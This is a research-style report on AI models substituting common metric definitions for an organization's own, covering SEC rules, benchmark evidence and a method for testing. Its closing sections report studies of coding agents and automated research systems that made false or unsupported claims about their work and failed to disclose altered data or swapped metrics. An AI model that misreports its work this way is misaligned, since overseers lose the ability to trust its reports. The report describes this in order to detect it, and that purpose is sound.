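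DXC is also a single case, so it cannot show how common such departures are. Researchers can read thousands of published definitions, but they seldom see the cost items behind a reported figure. The SEC established what happened at DXC from internal emails, contracts and spreadsheets. The accounting studies therefore give no substitution rate for people, so the claim that people make this error as often as models remains untested.

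### What the rules require

US rules let companies define their own adjusted measures but require them to show how they calculated them. Under the SEC's Regulation G, which dates from 2003, a company that publishes a non-GAAP measure must reconcile it with the closest official figure. A related rule requires filings to give the official figure at least equal prominence. Regulation G also bars adjusted measures made misleading by a false statement or omission, and the SEC found that DXC had violated this provision.

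How much a reconciliation reveals depends on how specific its lines are. If the company in the EBITDA example had included the forbidden 10 in a broader line called "integration costs", the reconciliation would still add up, but readers couldn't see the error. DXC's misclassified costs were in a similarly broad category.

The SEC's staff warn that a measure can mislead if a company adjusts for an item this year but not for a similar item last year, without disclosing the change and the reasons for it. Deloitte's *What Is a Potentially Misleading Non-GAAP Measure?* lists this among the main problems. Deloitte's *Consistency of Non-GAAP Measures* notes that companies may still change their measures for various reasons, and advises them to consider explaining how their measures differ from those of their peers.

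SEC guidance of January 2020 extended this approach to key performance indicators such as subscriber numbers and same-store sales. A company should define the metric, explain the calculation, and say why the metric is useful to investors and how management uses it. If the method changes, the company should consider disclosing what changed, why, and how the change affects the current and earlier figures. It may also need to restate the earlier figures.

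Restating matters most when a change would otherwise look like growth. Suppose the example company had adjusted EBITDA of 60 in 2026 and an identical year in 2027, but changed its definition in 2027 to add back stock compensation. It would report 70 for 2027, which would look like growth of 17%. If it also restated 2026 as 70, investors would see that performance had not improved.

IFRS 18, a new international accounting standard, goes further. It applies to financial years beginning on or after January 1, 2027, at companies that use international standards, which US companies generally do not. It covers "management-defined performance measures", the subtotals of income and expenses that a company uses in public communications to give management's view of its performance. Adjusted EBITDA would usually be one. Companies must disclose these measures in a note to the financial statements, explain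 how they calculate them, and reconcile each to the closest total or subtotal that the standards specify. If a calculation changes, they must explain why and restate the comparison figures unless that is impracticable.

Auditors have to examine the note because it is part of the financial statements, whereas in the United States adjusted measures are normally outside the audited statements. IFRS 18 still leaves the choice of adjustments to management, and it doesn't cover measures such as free cash flow or subscriber numbers.

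None of these rules makes companies use the same definition. The FASB considered requiring this for some financial measures after investors had often called for a project on the subject, though companies that prepare accounts rarely saw it as a priority. In its 2024 consultation, the board asked whether it should write standard definitions of common measures such as EBITDA or have companies bring their own measures into the audited statements, much as IFRS 18 does.

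FASB received 37 letters, only three of them from investors or their representatives. Its *Financial KPIs for Business Entities* (2025) reports broad agreement that companies' measures were not comparable, but little enthusiasm for either standard definitions or the IFRS-style option. More respondents doubted that standard definitions would help than thought they would. Many opposed the IFRS-style option because of its costs and the difficulty of auditing the measures. Some thought the measures were comparable enough, since their purpose is to let management explain its own business.

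In June 2026 the board decided not to take up the project and removed it from its research agenda, as Deloitte's *FASB Holds June 24 Meeting* records. US companies can therefore keep defining EBITDA in their own ways. A standard definition would have given models a single formula to learn, but companies would probably have kept publishing adjusted versions beside it, and models could still have used the standard formula in place of a company's adjusted one.

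### Whether the rules change what companies do

Early evidence suggests that the SEC's intervention in the early 2000s discouraged some of the weakest adjusted earnings measures. Kolev, Marquardt and McVay (2008), in *SEC Scrutiny and the Evolution of Non-GAAP Reporting*, found that the items companies excluded were more often temporary after the intervention. The companies that stopped publishing adjusted earnings had previously excluded more lasting items than those that continued.

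Jo and Yang studied a more targeted form of pressure, using SEC reviews from 2004 to 2016. The SEC reviews each public company's filings at least once every three years and can question particular points in a comment letter. One sample had 5,958 annual and quarterly reports that drew comment letters, and the SEC questioned adjusted measures in 1,615 of those reports. The other had 604 earnings releases that drew such questions and 674 that did not.

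Jo and Yang compared changes at companies whose SEC letters questioned their adjusted measures with changes at companies whose letters concerned other matters. The first group was more likely to stop publishing the measures. Those that continued wrote more about the measures and moved them away from the headlines, but the amounts they excluded did not fall significantly. They conclude that the letters changed how companies presented their adjusted earnings without significantly changing how companies calculated them.

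Companies were more likely to receive the letters if their official results were poor or their adjusted results were very prominent, but not if they excluded larger amounts. Part of the reason may be that the SEC's rules deal at length with prominence and explanation, which a reviewer can check from the filing alone.

The SEC expanded its guidance in 2016 and used comment letters against aggressive reporting, but this changed companies' calculations only briefly. Ashby and colleagues found that the persistence of excluded items fell noticeably, which suggests that companies were excluding fewer lasting costs, and later returned to nearly its 2016 level.

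These studies test whether outside pressure leads companies to choose more restrained adjustments. The fourth view needs narrower evidence on whether internal review makes preparers follow a definition the company has already chosen. DXC's experience mostly shows how such a review can fail. The assistant controller correctly suspected certain costs quarter after quarter, but had neither the documents to prove the errors nor the authority to stop the figures from being released.

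## How often models depart from a definition they were given

Redefine, the test that gives familiar words and symbols new meanings, measures substitution directly. The substitution rates calculated from Wu and Xiao's results on this test are 0.2% for GPT-6 Astra, 5.0% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 37.0% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

The nearest evidence for metrics and business rules comes from five benchmarks: EntSQL, FinIndices, DABstep, SpreadsheetBench 2 and GuideBench. Their scores combine all kinds of wrong answers, so they can set limits on how often models substitute a common definition for the one they were given, but they don't give the exact rate.

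### What an error rate can show

In this invented example, two models have the company's policy on stock compensation, and each answers 100 requests for adjusted EBITDA. Model A sometimes uses figures from the wrong quarter. Model B always reads the accounts correctly but never applies the policy.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for a quarter with stock compensation | 100 | 20 |
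| Of these, answered by the company's definition | 80 | 0 |
| Answered by the common definition | 5 | 20 |
| Wrong for another reason | 15 | 0 |
| Error rate over all 100 requests | 20% | 20% |
| Substitution rate | 6% | 100% |

Model A's error rate is well above its substitution rate because most of its errors have causes other than substitution. When the two definitions give different answers to every question, every substitution is an error, so the substitution rate can't exceed the error rate. Model B never followed the policy, but its error rate doesn't show this because its test included 80 quarters without stock compensation, for which the wrong definition gives the right number.

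### Finding a rule and applying it

EntSQL most closely resembles a company with its own manual. Liao and colleagues took its questions from logs of real requests at one company, and 96% require knowledge found in neither the question nor the table layout. Experts wrote the reference queries, short extracts of the relevant rules, and longer documents averaging roughly 3,000 to 4,000 words.

The best of the eight systems was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers also gave 212 of the questions to human experts.

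| | No rules | Full document | Short extracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, all 1,066 questions | 6.8% | 15.9% | 21.4% |
| Claude Code, sample of 212 | 6.1% | 14.6% | 20.3% |
| Human experts, same sample | 33.5% | 46.2% | 84.0% |

The experts' main difficulty was finding the rule. Their score rose by 38 points when they were given the extract, while the agent's rose by only six, so most of the agent's failures came at steps after finding the rule. With the extracts, the experts missed 34 questions and the agent missed 169. The agent therefore failed on at least 135 questions (64% of the sample) that the experts answered from the same text.

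The experts had an advantage. They answered a third of the questions without any rules, which suggests they already knew some of the company's conventions or could infer more from the tables.

A model that fails to apply a rule has not necessarily used the common definition instead. Liao and colleagues sorted 982 failures from one model, Qwen 3.6 Max, by the main fault in the query. The last column of the table shows when each fault could be a substitution.

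| Main fault | Share of failures | When it could be a substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong filter | 54.6% | The model left out a condition that only the company's definition contains |
| Wrong scope, such as the period or business unit | 14.4% | The model used the usual reporting period instead of the company's |
| Wrong aggregation | 10.0% | The model divided by the usual denominator |
| Other, including table links, calculations and syntax | 21.1% | The model used the usual formula |

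Each category also includes faults unrelated to definitions, such as a misspelled product code in a filter, so the breakdown shows where to look for substitutions but not how many there were.

It is also unclear how many of these 982 failures occurred when the model had the rules. Qwen's scores imply about 1,005 failures without the rules, 932 with the documents and 892 with the extracts, none of which matches 982. Any failure without the rules is a case of missing information, not a departure from a definition the model was given.

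The finance questions sharply lower the overall scores. Even with the extracts, the eight systems averaged 0.1% on the 351 questions about profit, revenue and EBITA (a relative of EBITDA that does not add back depreciation). Without these questions, Claude Code's score with extracts would be about 32%. Substituting common definitions is unlikely to explain a score so close to zero on its own, because a model that did so should sometimes get the right number by chance. Nearly half the finance questions needed queries in the longest category, and a query counted as correct only if its entire result matched the reference.

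Long queries can't explain everything, however. On the 148 questions with the shortest reference queries, no system scored above 35.1% with the extracts.

### Formulas in the prompt

In *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested each model with the formulas in the question, where they were easy to find, and without them. Their benchmark, FinIndices, uses the full financial statements of listed Chinese companies, which average about 16,000 tokens (word fragments) per question. The main test has 483 questions that ask for one value and 157 that ask for a table of several metrics or periods.

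| | One value, with formula | One value, without | Table, with formulas | Table, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.6% | 64.9% | 70.7% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 78.5% | 58.2% | 72.8% | 34.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.5% | 65.8% | 65.6% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.3% | 60.9% | 66.9% | 34.2% |

A table counts as correct only if every value in it is right. Tables in the whole dataset average about eight values, so Qwen's 72.8% would correspond to roughly 96% accuracy per value if errors were independent.

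The drop in accuracy without formulas does not measure how often models replace a given definition with a common one. The researchers took their formulas from textbooks, accounting standards and a standard framework for analyzing financial statements, so the reference answers already use common definitions. A model may get an answer wrong because it hasn't learned the formula or has learned a different version. In one example, the reference formula for return on assets divides annualized profit by the average of opening and closing assets, which gives 1.217%. The model divided by closing assets alone and got 1.208%.

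The results with formulas are more useful here because the supplied definition is seldom unusual, so substituting the common definition can explain few of the errors that remain. The best model still got one value in five wrong. Tong and colleagues describe models that used year-to-date figures when the question concerned a single quarter, or took a number from the neighboring column. A company that tests a model on its own metrics should expect errors like these as well, and should not count them as departures from its definitions.

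One of the paper's cases does look like a departure. The question asked for the cash return on investment of Xiangtan Electric, a Chinese manufacturer, for the third quarter of 2018, and the prompt included this formula:

cash return on investment = operating cash flow ÷ (cash paid for fixed assets + dividends − financial expenses)

The model added up the first two items in the denominator, about 386 million yuan, and did not subtract the financial expenses. It answered 0.4 when the correct figure was 0.5. With invented values of 160 million for operating cash flow and 60 million for financial expenses, the calculations would be:

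| | Denominator | Result | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula in the prompt | 386 − 60 = 326 | 160 ÷ 326 = 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Model's version | 386 | 160 ÷ 386 = 0.41 | 0.4 |

This resembles the adjusted EBITDA error, in which a model follows most of a definition and gets one item wrong. Tong and colleagues call it disobedience and attribute it to models being rigid when given a custom formula. But the model may have overlooked the last term. Calling the error substitution would require evidence that the simpler denominator is the common one, or that the model makes the same omission repeatedly. The case is one of five that the researchers chose as illustrations, so it can't be used to estimate how often such errors occur.

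A supplied formula can also contain undefined terms. FinIndices calculates total invested capital by adding equity and liabilities and subtracting "non-interest-bearing liabilities". The balance sheet doesn't label which liabilities bear interest, so the model has to classify more than 30 items. For Fute Technology, one of the companies in the benchmark, the correct figure for 2024 is 1,154 million yuan. This excludes 215 million of notes payable, because in Chinese accounts these are normally interest-free debts to suppliers. In American accounts, notes payable usually bear interest. A model that applied the American meaning would follow the formula exactly and still report 1,369 million, 19% too high.

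Asking for several metrics at once may make such shortcuts more likely. Gemini correctly calculated one company's ratio of net operating income to total profit as 104.0%. In a table of that ratio and four other metrics for another company, it gave the ratio as 129.8% instead of 94.1%, because it subtracted only costs from revenue, ignoring losses on impaired assets. Tong and colleagues attribute the error to the effort of producing a table. One pair of questions about different companies is weak evidence for that, although the lower scores on tables are consistent with it.

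### Rules that the text only implies

Egg, Iglesias Goyanes and colleagues (2025) found in *DABstep* that it matters whether a manual states a formula outright or leaves the reader to work out a rule from several passages. They adapted questions from analysts' work at the payments company Adyen and gave models a manual, data on more than 138,000 payments and about 1,000 fee rules. The models could run code and take up to ten steps.

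In early 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini did best on the 378 hard questions, answering 14.55% correctly. On the 72 easy questions, which required little use of the manual, it answered 76.4% correctly.

Egg and colleagues read the failed attempts and found that models were good at following formulas stated explicitly in the manual, but much more likely to miss a rule that the manual only implied or one that depended on combining several rules. The models also often began calculating before they had read the section that defined the terms. The researchers call these observations preliminary and give no counts.

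A model that starts work before reading the manual will probably calculate a fraud rate using the definition it learned in training, just as it would if it had no manual. In the DABstep findings, this is the clearest way that a model comes to substitute a common definition for the organization's own, and it can happen without the model having to choose between the two.

The paper's detailed example shows a different failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to list the fees that applied to a bookstore on January 10, 2023. It opened the manual in its second step, then matched fees to the store by card brand, account type, business category and a few other characteristics. Some fees also depend on a merchant's fraud rate and sales volume for the month, which the model needed to calculate from the payments. It skipped that calculation and listed 32 fees, some of which did not apply. The model had the rule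 and failed to use it, but it did not substitute a common definition, because none exists for this merchant's fees.

DABstep's error rate also depends on a small number of rules. DABstep derives its 378 hard questions from 23 original questions by changing the dates, merchants and other details. Each original therefore has about 16 versions, and a model that misses one rule can fail all of them.

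Spreadsheets often contain no written definitions, so a model that adds a row has to infer the company's convention from the existing formulas. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) has 321 tasks in which a model completes or corrects a business workbook, or makes charts from one. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the eight models tested, scored 34.9% overall. On the financial modeling tasks, it got 89.7% of the required cells right on average, but only 34% of the finished workbooks were entirely correct.

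One of its failures resembles substitution, but the main problem was that Claude's formulas pointed to the wrong rows. Claude was asked to fill in missing cells in a bank's financial model, and it wrote formulas from general knowledge without checking how the workbook calculated similar rows. For book value per share, it divided total equity by shares outstanding, as a textbook would. Only 3 of 73 cells were right. A formula that divides the wrong two numbers does not follow the common definition either, and one of the affected cells displayed an error message, which a user would notice.

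In another task, Claude made roughly the opposite error when calculating Procter & Gamble's debt-to-equity ratio. The row below calculated debt as a share of total capital and counted both short-term and long-term borrowing as debt. Claude copied that definition of debt. The reference answer counted only long-term borrowing, which is the convention for this ratio according to the benchmark, so Claude's figure for one period was 0.459 instead of 0.227.

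Here the model took its definition of debt from the company's workbook, and the benchmark marked it wrong for not using the common one. The benchmark's answer is also open to dispute, since many analysts include short-term borrowing in the ratio. An error rate that includes such cases counts some attempts to follow an organization's own definition as failures.

### Guidelines that change few answers

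*GuideBench* (Diao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,272 tasks with guidelines that can contradict common sense. In one kind of task, a model decides whether two products are identical, and a change in the guidelines can reverse the answer. The researchers had a model rewrite some of the rules to imitate such changes. Their main scores combine results for the original and rewritten rules, so they don't show whether models make more errors after a change.

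Overall, DeepSeek-R1 answered 87.3% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 86.5%, and both are now old models. But GPT-4o still scored 80.9% when Diao and colleagues removed the guidelines, so most of the questions could not show whether it was following them.

The two scores are compatible with very different behavior. GPT-4o got about 243 questions wrong without guidelines and about 172 wrong with them. If all 172 were among the original 243, the guidelines failed to correct 71% of the original errors. If none were, the guidelines corrected every original error, and all 172 errors were new. Only a question-by-question comparison of the answers could show how many were new.

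The math tasks are harder to answer without the rules, and scores were much lower. GPT-4o got 13.5% right with the guidelines and 7.7% without them. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, got 65.4%. The difference between the two models suggests many of GPT-4o's errors came from difficulty with the calculation, though reasoning can also help a model follow an unfamiliar rule.

### Newer models

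Later models do better on tests that supply the rules. The table shows scores for successive versions of Claude Sonnet on DABstep's hard questions. The first two scores come from Egg and colleagues, and the other two from Wizwand's *Data Analysis on DABStep hard*, a collection of results from January 2026.

| Model | Hard questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.8% |
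| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.0% |

The two sources may have used different setups, which can change the results a good deal. Wizwand lists GPT-5 at 28.3% but its successor, GPT-5.1, at 13.2%, even with a high level of reasoning.

High rankings on the DABstep leaderboard depend on the software around the model as well as the model. In *Beyond Fine-tuning*, Gao (2026) attributes a first place for the database company OceanBase to keeping metric definitions, procedures and tested code under version control. The system tried competing interpretations of a rule, compared the results with known answers and kept the interpretation that worked. NVIDIA's *Build an Agent That Thinks Like a Data Scientist* (2026) reported in March that the company's agent ranked first. MotherDuck's perfect score on 445 payment questions was probably on the same benchmark, which has 450 questions.

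These results show that a system can learn to apply the rules in Adyen's manual almost without error. They are poor evidence of how well it would apply a manual it has never seen, because OceanBase and MotherDuck both used feedback on answers to refine their rules. By August 2026, Adyen and Hugging Face's *DABStep Leaderboard* had closed its validated rankings to new entries, ahead of a second version of the benchmark.

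FinIndices allows a cleaner comparison because it tested older and newer models on the same questions. With the formula in the prompt, scores on single values rose from 75.8% for GPT-5.4 to 77.3% for GPT-5.5, from 68.8% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 76.2% for Qwen3.7-Plus, and from 50.9% for GLM-5 to 60.5% for GLM-5.2. On tables, none of the newer models beat its predecessor by as much as two points.

All of these figures cover errors in general, so a model can score higher by writing better code or reading long statements more carefully, without following definitions more faithfully. Only Redefine shows a fall in substitution itself, between the original contest and the leading models of 2026.

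As models get better at writing queries, fewer failures come from bad code, so substitution could make up a growing share of the errors that remain. In Patel and colleagues' tests, most of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures already came from misread meanings, though not all of these were substitutions.

### An estimate

A leading 2026 model given a short, explicit definition next to the question probably substitutes the common one in no more than a few percent of cases where the two definitions give different answers. The Redefine rates of 0.2% and 5.0% support this, as does *GROUND*. Supplying the definitions in *GROUND* eliminated formula, unit and filter errors in 100 answers, though zero errors in 100 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

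Wu and Xiao's contract questions allow a similar calculation. On the 671 questions built around special definitions, GPT-5.6 Terra got about 153 wrong without the definition and 12 wrong with it. Even if all 12 were among those 153, the model departed from the definition on at most 8% of them. Wu and Xiao's other set of contract questions gives a much higher upper bound, 49%, but because of the flaws in that set, the true rate is probably far lower.

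The estimate applies to a single rule, so models will probably depart more often from a definition that combines several unusual rules. Cheaper models can do much worse, as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did on Redefine, though that test may overstate how much trouble they have with business definitions.

For rules in a long manual, or rules that a workbook only implies, failure rates are too high to set a useful upper limit on how often models substitute the common definition. The best systems failed on 84% of EntSQL's questions when given full documents, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed on 63% of DABstep's hard questions. The failures that researchers have described in detail are mostly omitted conditions, wrong periods and wrong cell references. Some of the omitted conditions could be substitutions, because leaving out a company's special filter often produces exactly the common definition. Those cases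 can't be distinguished from simple oversights using the published scores.

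## How to detect a substituted definition

Published error rates combine substitution with other mistakes, but a company can measure substitution in its own system by using test cases where its definition and the common one give different answers. Figures in live reports are harder to check because there are no known correct answers to compare them with.

### A test in four steps

Suppose a retailer counts customers as active if they placed an order in the past 90 days and did not get a refund for it. The common definition, in this example, counts anyone who ordered in the past 30 days. The first step is to write both definitions as code:

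```sql
-- Local definition
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id) FROM orders
WHERE order_date > DATE('2026-06-30', '-90 days')
  AND order_date <= '2026-06-30'
  AND refunded = 0;

-- Common definition
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id) FROM orders
WHERE order_date > DATE('2026-06-30', '-30 days')
  AND order_date <= '2026-06-30';
```

Writing code settles details that a policy can leave open, such as whether an order placed exactly 90 days ago counts. But the code may also be wrong. In *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, Liu, Wu and Fang (2026) checked expert-written reference queries for 106 questions in a public finance benchmark and found likely errors in 23 to 27 of them. One query looked up a 1997 date for a question about 1998. *SpotIt* (2025) likewise traced many apparent model errors to faulty reference queries or ambiguous questions.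 One safeguard is to have two people write the code separately from the same policy and compare the results. Zhu and colleagues compared two separately written programs, which agreed in all 792 valid comparisons.

The second step is to build discriminating cases. Here is a small one:

| Customer | Order | Active by local definition | Active by common definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 days ago, kept | Yes | Yes |
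| Ben | 60 days ago, kept | Yes | No |
| Cal | 60 days ago, kept | Yes | No |
| Dee | 10 days ago, refunded | No | Yes |
| Total | | 3 | 2 |

Without Cal, both definitions would give 2, even though they count different people. With all four customers, the answer also shows when a model has followed only part of the organization's definition. A model that uses the 90-day window but doesn't exclude refunds gets 4, and one that excludes refunds but uses the 30-day window gets 1.

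Zhu and colleagues tested a systematic way to choose such data. They listed the ways a query could depart from a definition, such as assigning a refund to the wrong month, and picked small sales ledgers on which each departure would change the result. They also required every ledger to be possible in practice, so no refund could exceed the payment. Running each query on eight chosen ledgers exposed 137 of the 144 wrong queries in their main test. Eight ledgers picked without regard to the definitions exposed 127, and the current data alone exposed 81. None of the three checks rejected any of the 36 queries that matched the definition on every ledger.

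When a model writes queries, testing them on more ledgers takes little extra work because software can run the same query on all of them. Running the queries on just two ledgers, the current data and one chosen addition, exposed 118 wrong queries. If the model instead reads the figures in the prompt and returns a number, each new ledger requires another question to the model.

In the third step, the tester puts the questions to the system employees use, with its usual documents and tools, and sorts the answers by whether they match the local definition, the common one or neither. A person should read the answers that match neither. Some answers in *GROUND*, for example, counted as wrong only because they used a different table layout or because the question did not name a year. Others will be real errors unrelated to definitions. In a pilot by Zhu and colleagues, the most frequent fault was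 a query that returned zero net sales whenever the period contained no refunds.

The last step is to calculate the substitution rate:

substitution rate = common ÷ (common + local)

The formula follows the memorization ratio, which Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) defined in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They altered a passage to say that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, then asked a model who the United States fought in the First World War. "Germany" counted as the memorized answer and "Taiwan" as the answer from the passage, and the ratio ignores any other answer.

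They used only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) explains that a low ratio does not show that a model preferred the passage if the model may never have known the original answer. The equivalent for metrics is to keep only the cases where the model produces the common answer when given no definition. Otherwise, a model that can't calculate the common version could appear to follow the company's policy.

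### How much a result proves

Suppose a tester runs 200 discriminating cases and gets 164 local answers, 22 common answers and 14 that match neither. The substitution rate excludes the last 14, so it is 22 ÷ 186, or 11.8%. Dividing by all 200 would give 11.0%, which is the share of all cases that got the common answer. It is easy to use the wrong denominator. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) lists six corrections to its own scoring, three of which fixed this kind of mistake. Reporting all three counts lets readers check the calculation and see how many answers the rate leaves out. A 50% rate means little if it comes from five common and five local answers and the other 190 matched neither.

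A different set of 200 cases would give a somewhat different rate. The Wilson interval estimates the range of plausible true rates. For an observed rate *p*, a number of cases *n* and a confidence level of 95% (*z* = 1.96), its limits are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.118 and *n* = 186, the interval is about 7.9% to 17.3%. A smaller test would give a much wider interval, such as roughly 4% to 21% for five substitutions in 50 cases.

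The simpler textbook interval works poorly for small tests and for rates near zero. If a model makes no substitutions in the test, the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as though the test had proved that the model never substitutes. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) therefore recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses Wilson intervals for yes-or-no outcomes.

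If a test finds no substitutions in 300 cases, the true rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of cases, gives the same limit. The Wilson formula gives a slightly higher limit of 1.3%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the harms of medical treatments, says that anyone who sees zero events should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. Only cases where the two definitions give different results can reveal a substitution, so if just 60 of the 300 do, the limit rises to 5%.

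These calculations assume the cases are independent, but the answers to 20 questions about one metric are often right or wrong together. If 20 of the 22 substitutions concern active customers, the model almost always gets that metric wrong and almost never substitutes on the others. The overall rate of 11.8% would describe neither situation, so the tester should also report a rate for each metric. Zhu and colleagues accounted for this dependence by grouping all the queries based on one pair of definitions when they calculated their intervals.

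A single run can also be misleading. Zhu and colleagues had two small models write each query three times, with some randomness in the output. In 65 of the 144 groups of three, some attempts were wrong and others were not. Repeating each question shows whether a model substitutes a definition consistently, but the repeated answers are not independent cases.

### Comparison conditions

The main test shows how often a model substitutes the common definition, but not why. Running the same cases under other conditions can narrow down the cause. The results below are invented.

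| Condition | Local | Common | Neither | Substitution rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short definition beside the question | 164 | 22 | 14 | 11.8% |
| No definition | 4 | 182 | 14 | 97.8% |
| Metric renamed "M-17" | 183 | 3 | 14 | 1.6% |
| Definition inside a long manual | 118 | 60 | 22 | 33.7% |
| Model states its own definition first | 150 | 36 | 14 | 19.4% |

Given no definition, this model nearly always uses the common one, so the tester has correctly identified its default. Supplying the organization's definition prevents most substitutions but not all. If the substitution rate were nearly the same with and without that definition, the model would be making little use of it.

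Renaming the metric isolates the effect of its familiar name. The tester replaces "active customers" with a meaningless label in both the definition and the question, and leaves the rules and data unchanged. The rate falls to 1.6%, so the model can apply the rules, and most of the remaining substitutions depend on the familiar name. Wang used the same design in the experiment that redefined "doctor" as "forest". Even a bland word has some associations, so Wang averaged the results over several neutral replacements for "doctor". The familiar word interfered less in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions, so a company should run this comparison on the model it uses.

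Putting the definition in a long manual tests whether the model finds and uses it among many other rules. In this example, moving the definition from a short note to the manual raises the rate from 11.8% to 33.7%, which suggests that a shorter manual or a better search would help. The tester should try the definition at the beginning, middle and end of the manual.

A tester can find out which definition a model has learned by asking it to define the metric in a separate conversation. In *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) first questioned each model without any supporting text and kept only the facts it had learned. These facts differed between models, so one set had 3,001 questions for GPT-4o but only 1,801 for GPT-4o-mini.

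*KoAGE* (2026), a study of Korean words, shows why it can matter to separate terms a model can define from terms it cannot. Among words that predated the models' training cutoff, supplying a definition raised accuracy by 5.3 points for words a model could not define and by 0.2 points for words it could. An average over all the words would have hidden this difference.

Asking the model to define the metric before calculating it, in the same conversation, tests whether the stated definition influences the calculation, as a stated answer did in Jeripity Venkata's study of facts. Cheng and colleagues tried an instruction of this kind, but they also told the model to trust its own knowledge if the text disagreed. A test of metrics should leave that part out, because a model that followed it would make the error being measured.

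In a further test not shown in the table, the tester changes the definition and checks whether the answer changes too. If the policy now counts refunded orders, the correct answer for the four customers rises from 3 to 4. A model that still answers 3 may have learned the old definition from the company's public filings or copied it from an old query elsewhere in the prompt. Its earlier correct answers would then be no evidence that it reads the supplied policy, and it would give wrong answers after the company changed its definition.

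### Recomputing a live figure

The simplest way to check a figure in a live report is to calculate the metric under both definitions and see which result the figure matches. This requires working code for the organization's own definition. If that code can answer the whole request, the company may as well publish the code's result, and Zhu and colleagues make the same point about trusted metric software. Recomputing is more useful for old reports, spreadsheets and existing queries.

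The check can't show which definition the system used in a period when both definitions give the same result. Rounding can also hide a difference, since fraud rates of 0.0331% and 0.0334% both appear as 0.033%. If the system saves the query, the reviewer can run it on the test cases where the two definitions give different results.

Errors can also cancel in real data. A reconciliation brings them into view by listing every difference between the two definitions. For an invented retailer, it might look like this:

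| | Customers |
|---|---|
| Ordered in the past 30 days (common definition) | 1,000 |
| Less: got refunds on all their orders in the past 90 days | −60 |
| Plus: kept an order from 31 to 90 days ago and placed none since | +420 |
| Active customers (local definition) | 1,360 |

If the second adjustment were also 60, both definitions would give 1,000, so the total would look right whichever one the model had used. But the two lists would differ by 120 people, and a marketing team that used the wrong list would write to 60 customers it should have left out. Comparing the lists, or breaking the total down by region or month, can reveal this kind of error.

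The reconciliation needs a line for every rule in the policy, even when the amount is zero. If every line is zero, the definitions give the same figure for that period, so the figure can't show which one was used. Software should calculate the lines from the data, because a model that writes the reconciliation afterwards may describe the policy rather than the query it ran. Broad categories can still hide an error, as DXC's did.

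### Stated methods and executed code

The definition in a model's answer may be correct even when its calculation uses a different one. The closest evidence on how often this happens comes from software development and automated research rather than financial reporting.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) compared 435 reports by coding agents with the records of their work. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported. Each report contained about six checkable claims, most of them accurate.

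In one case, an agent reported that a program removed certain sessions from a list before displaying it. The agent had written the filter and the tests passed, but under one condition the program never collected the information the filter needed, so it removed nothing. A refund rule in a database query can fail in a similar way. A reviewer who only looks for the word "refunded" in the code would miss the fault, but running the query on a case with refunds would expose it.

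Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, came closer to testing metrics. They gave two automated research systems two unusual measures of accuracy, with their definitions, and recorded which measures the systems reported. In 16 of 40 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported neither, and used alternatives such as the well-known F1 score or measures it had devised. This error is easier to notice than a substituted definition, which usually changes the formula but keeps the metric's name. In other experiments, both systems sometimes used only part of the supplied data or generated new data, and some of the resulting papers did not disclose this.

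Reports also leave out details that a reviewer needs. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model answered 4,799 questions about what had happened during 37 coding tasks. It scored 52.0% when it read only the agents' messages to the user and 92.7% when it read the full record. The largest category of missing information was events the agents had mentioned without enough detail. Adding a bare mention of an event did not help the model answer questions about it.

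"Calculated according to company policy" is one such bare mention. A useful note gives the time window, how refunds were treated and the reporting date, and software can extract these from the query that ran. Asking the agent may also help, since the agents in this study answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when asked directly. But the reviewer still needs the query to confirm the answer.

Software can compare a report with the work records. Yang and colleagues built a detector with GPT-6 Astra and instructions based on the kinds of false claim they had seen. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When they asked the same model to find unfaithful claims without those instructions, it found 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. Such a detector checks only whether the report matches the work. If a model used a 30-day window and says so, the report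 is faithful even though the company's definition requires 90 days.

### Using another model as the reviewer

Companies also use models to judge whether a query answers the question correctly, but the judge may itself apply a common definition instead of the company's. Liu and colleagues studied one such judge, GPT-4o-mini, which a company used to screen queries about telecom customers. One column in the customer table contained grades from A to E, plus a code "z" for customers who had not provided the information. The judge treated only A to D as valid and rejected correct queries that included E or z. The researchers attributed about two-thirds of the false alarms they examined to this error.

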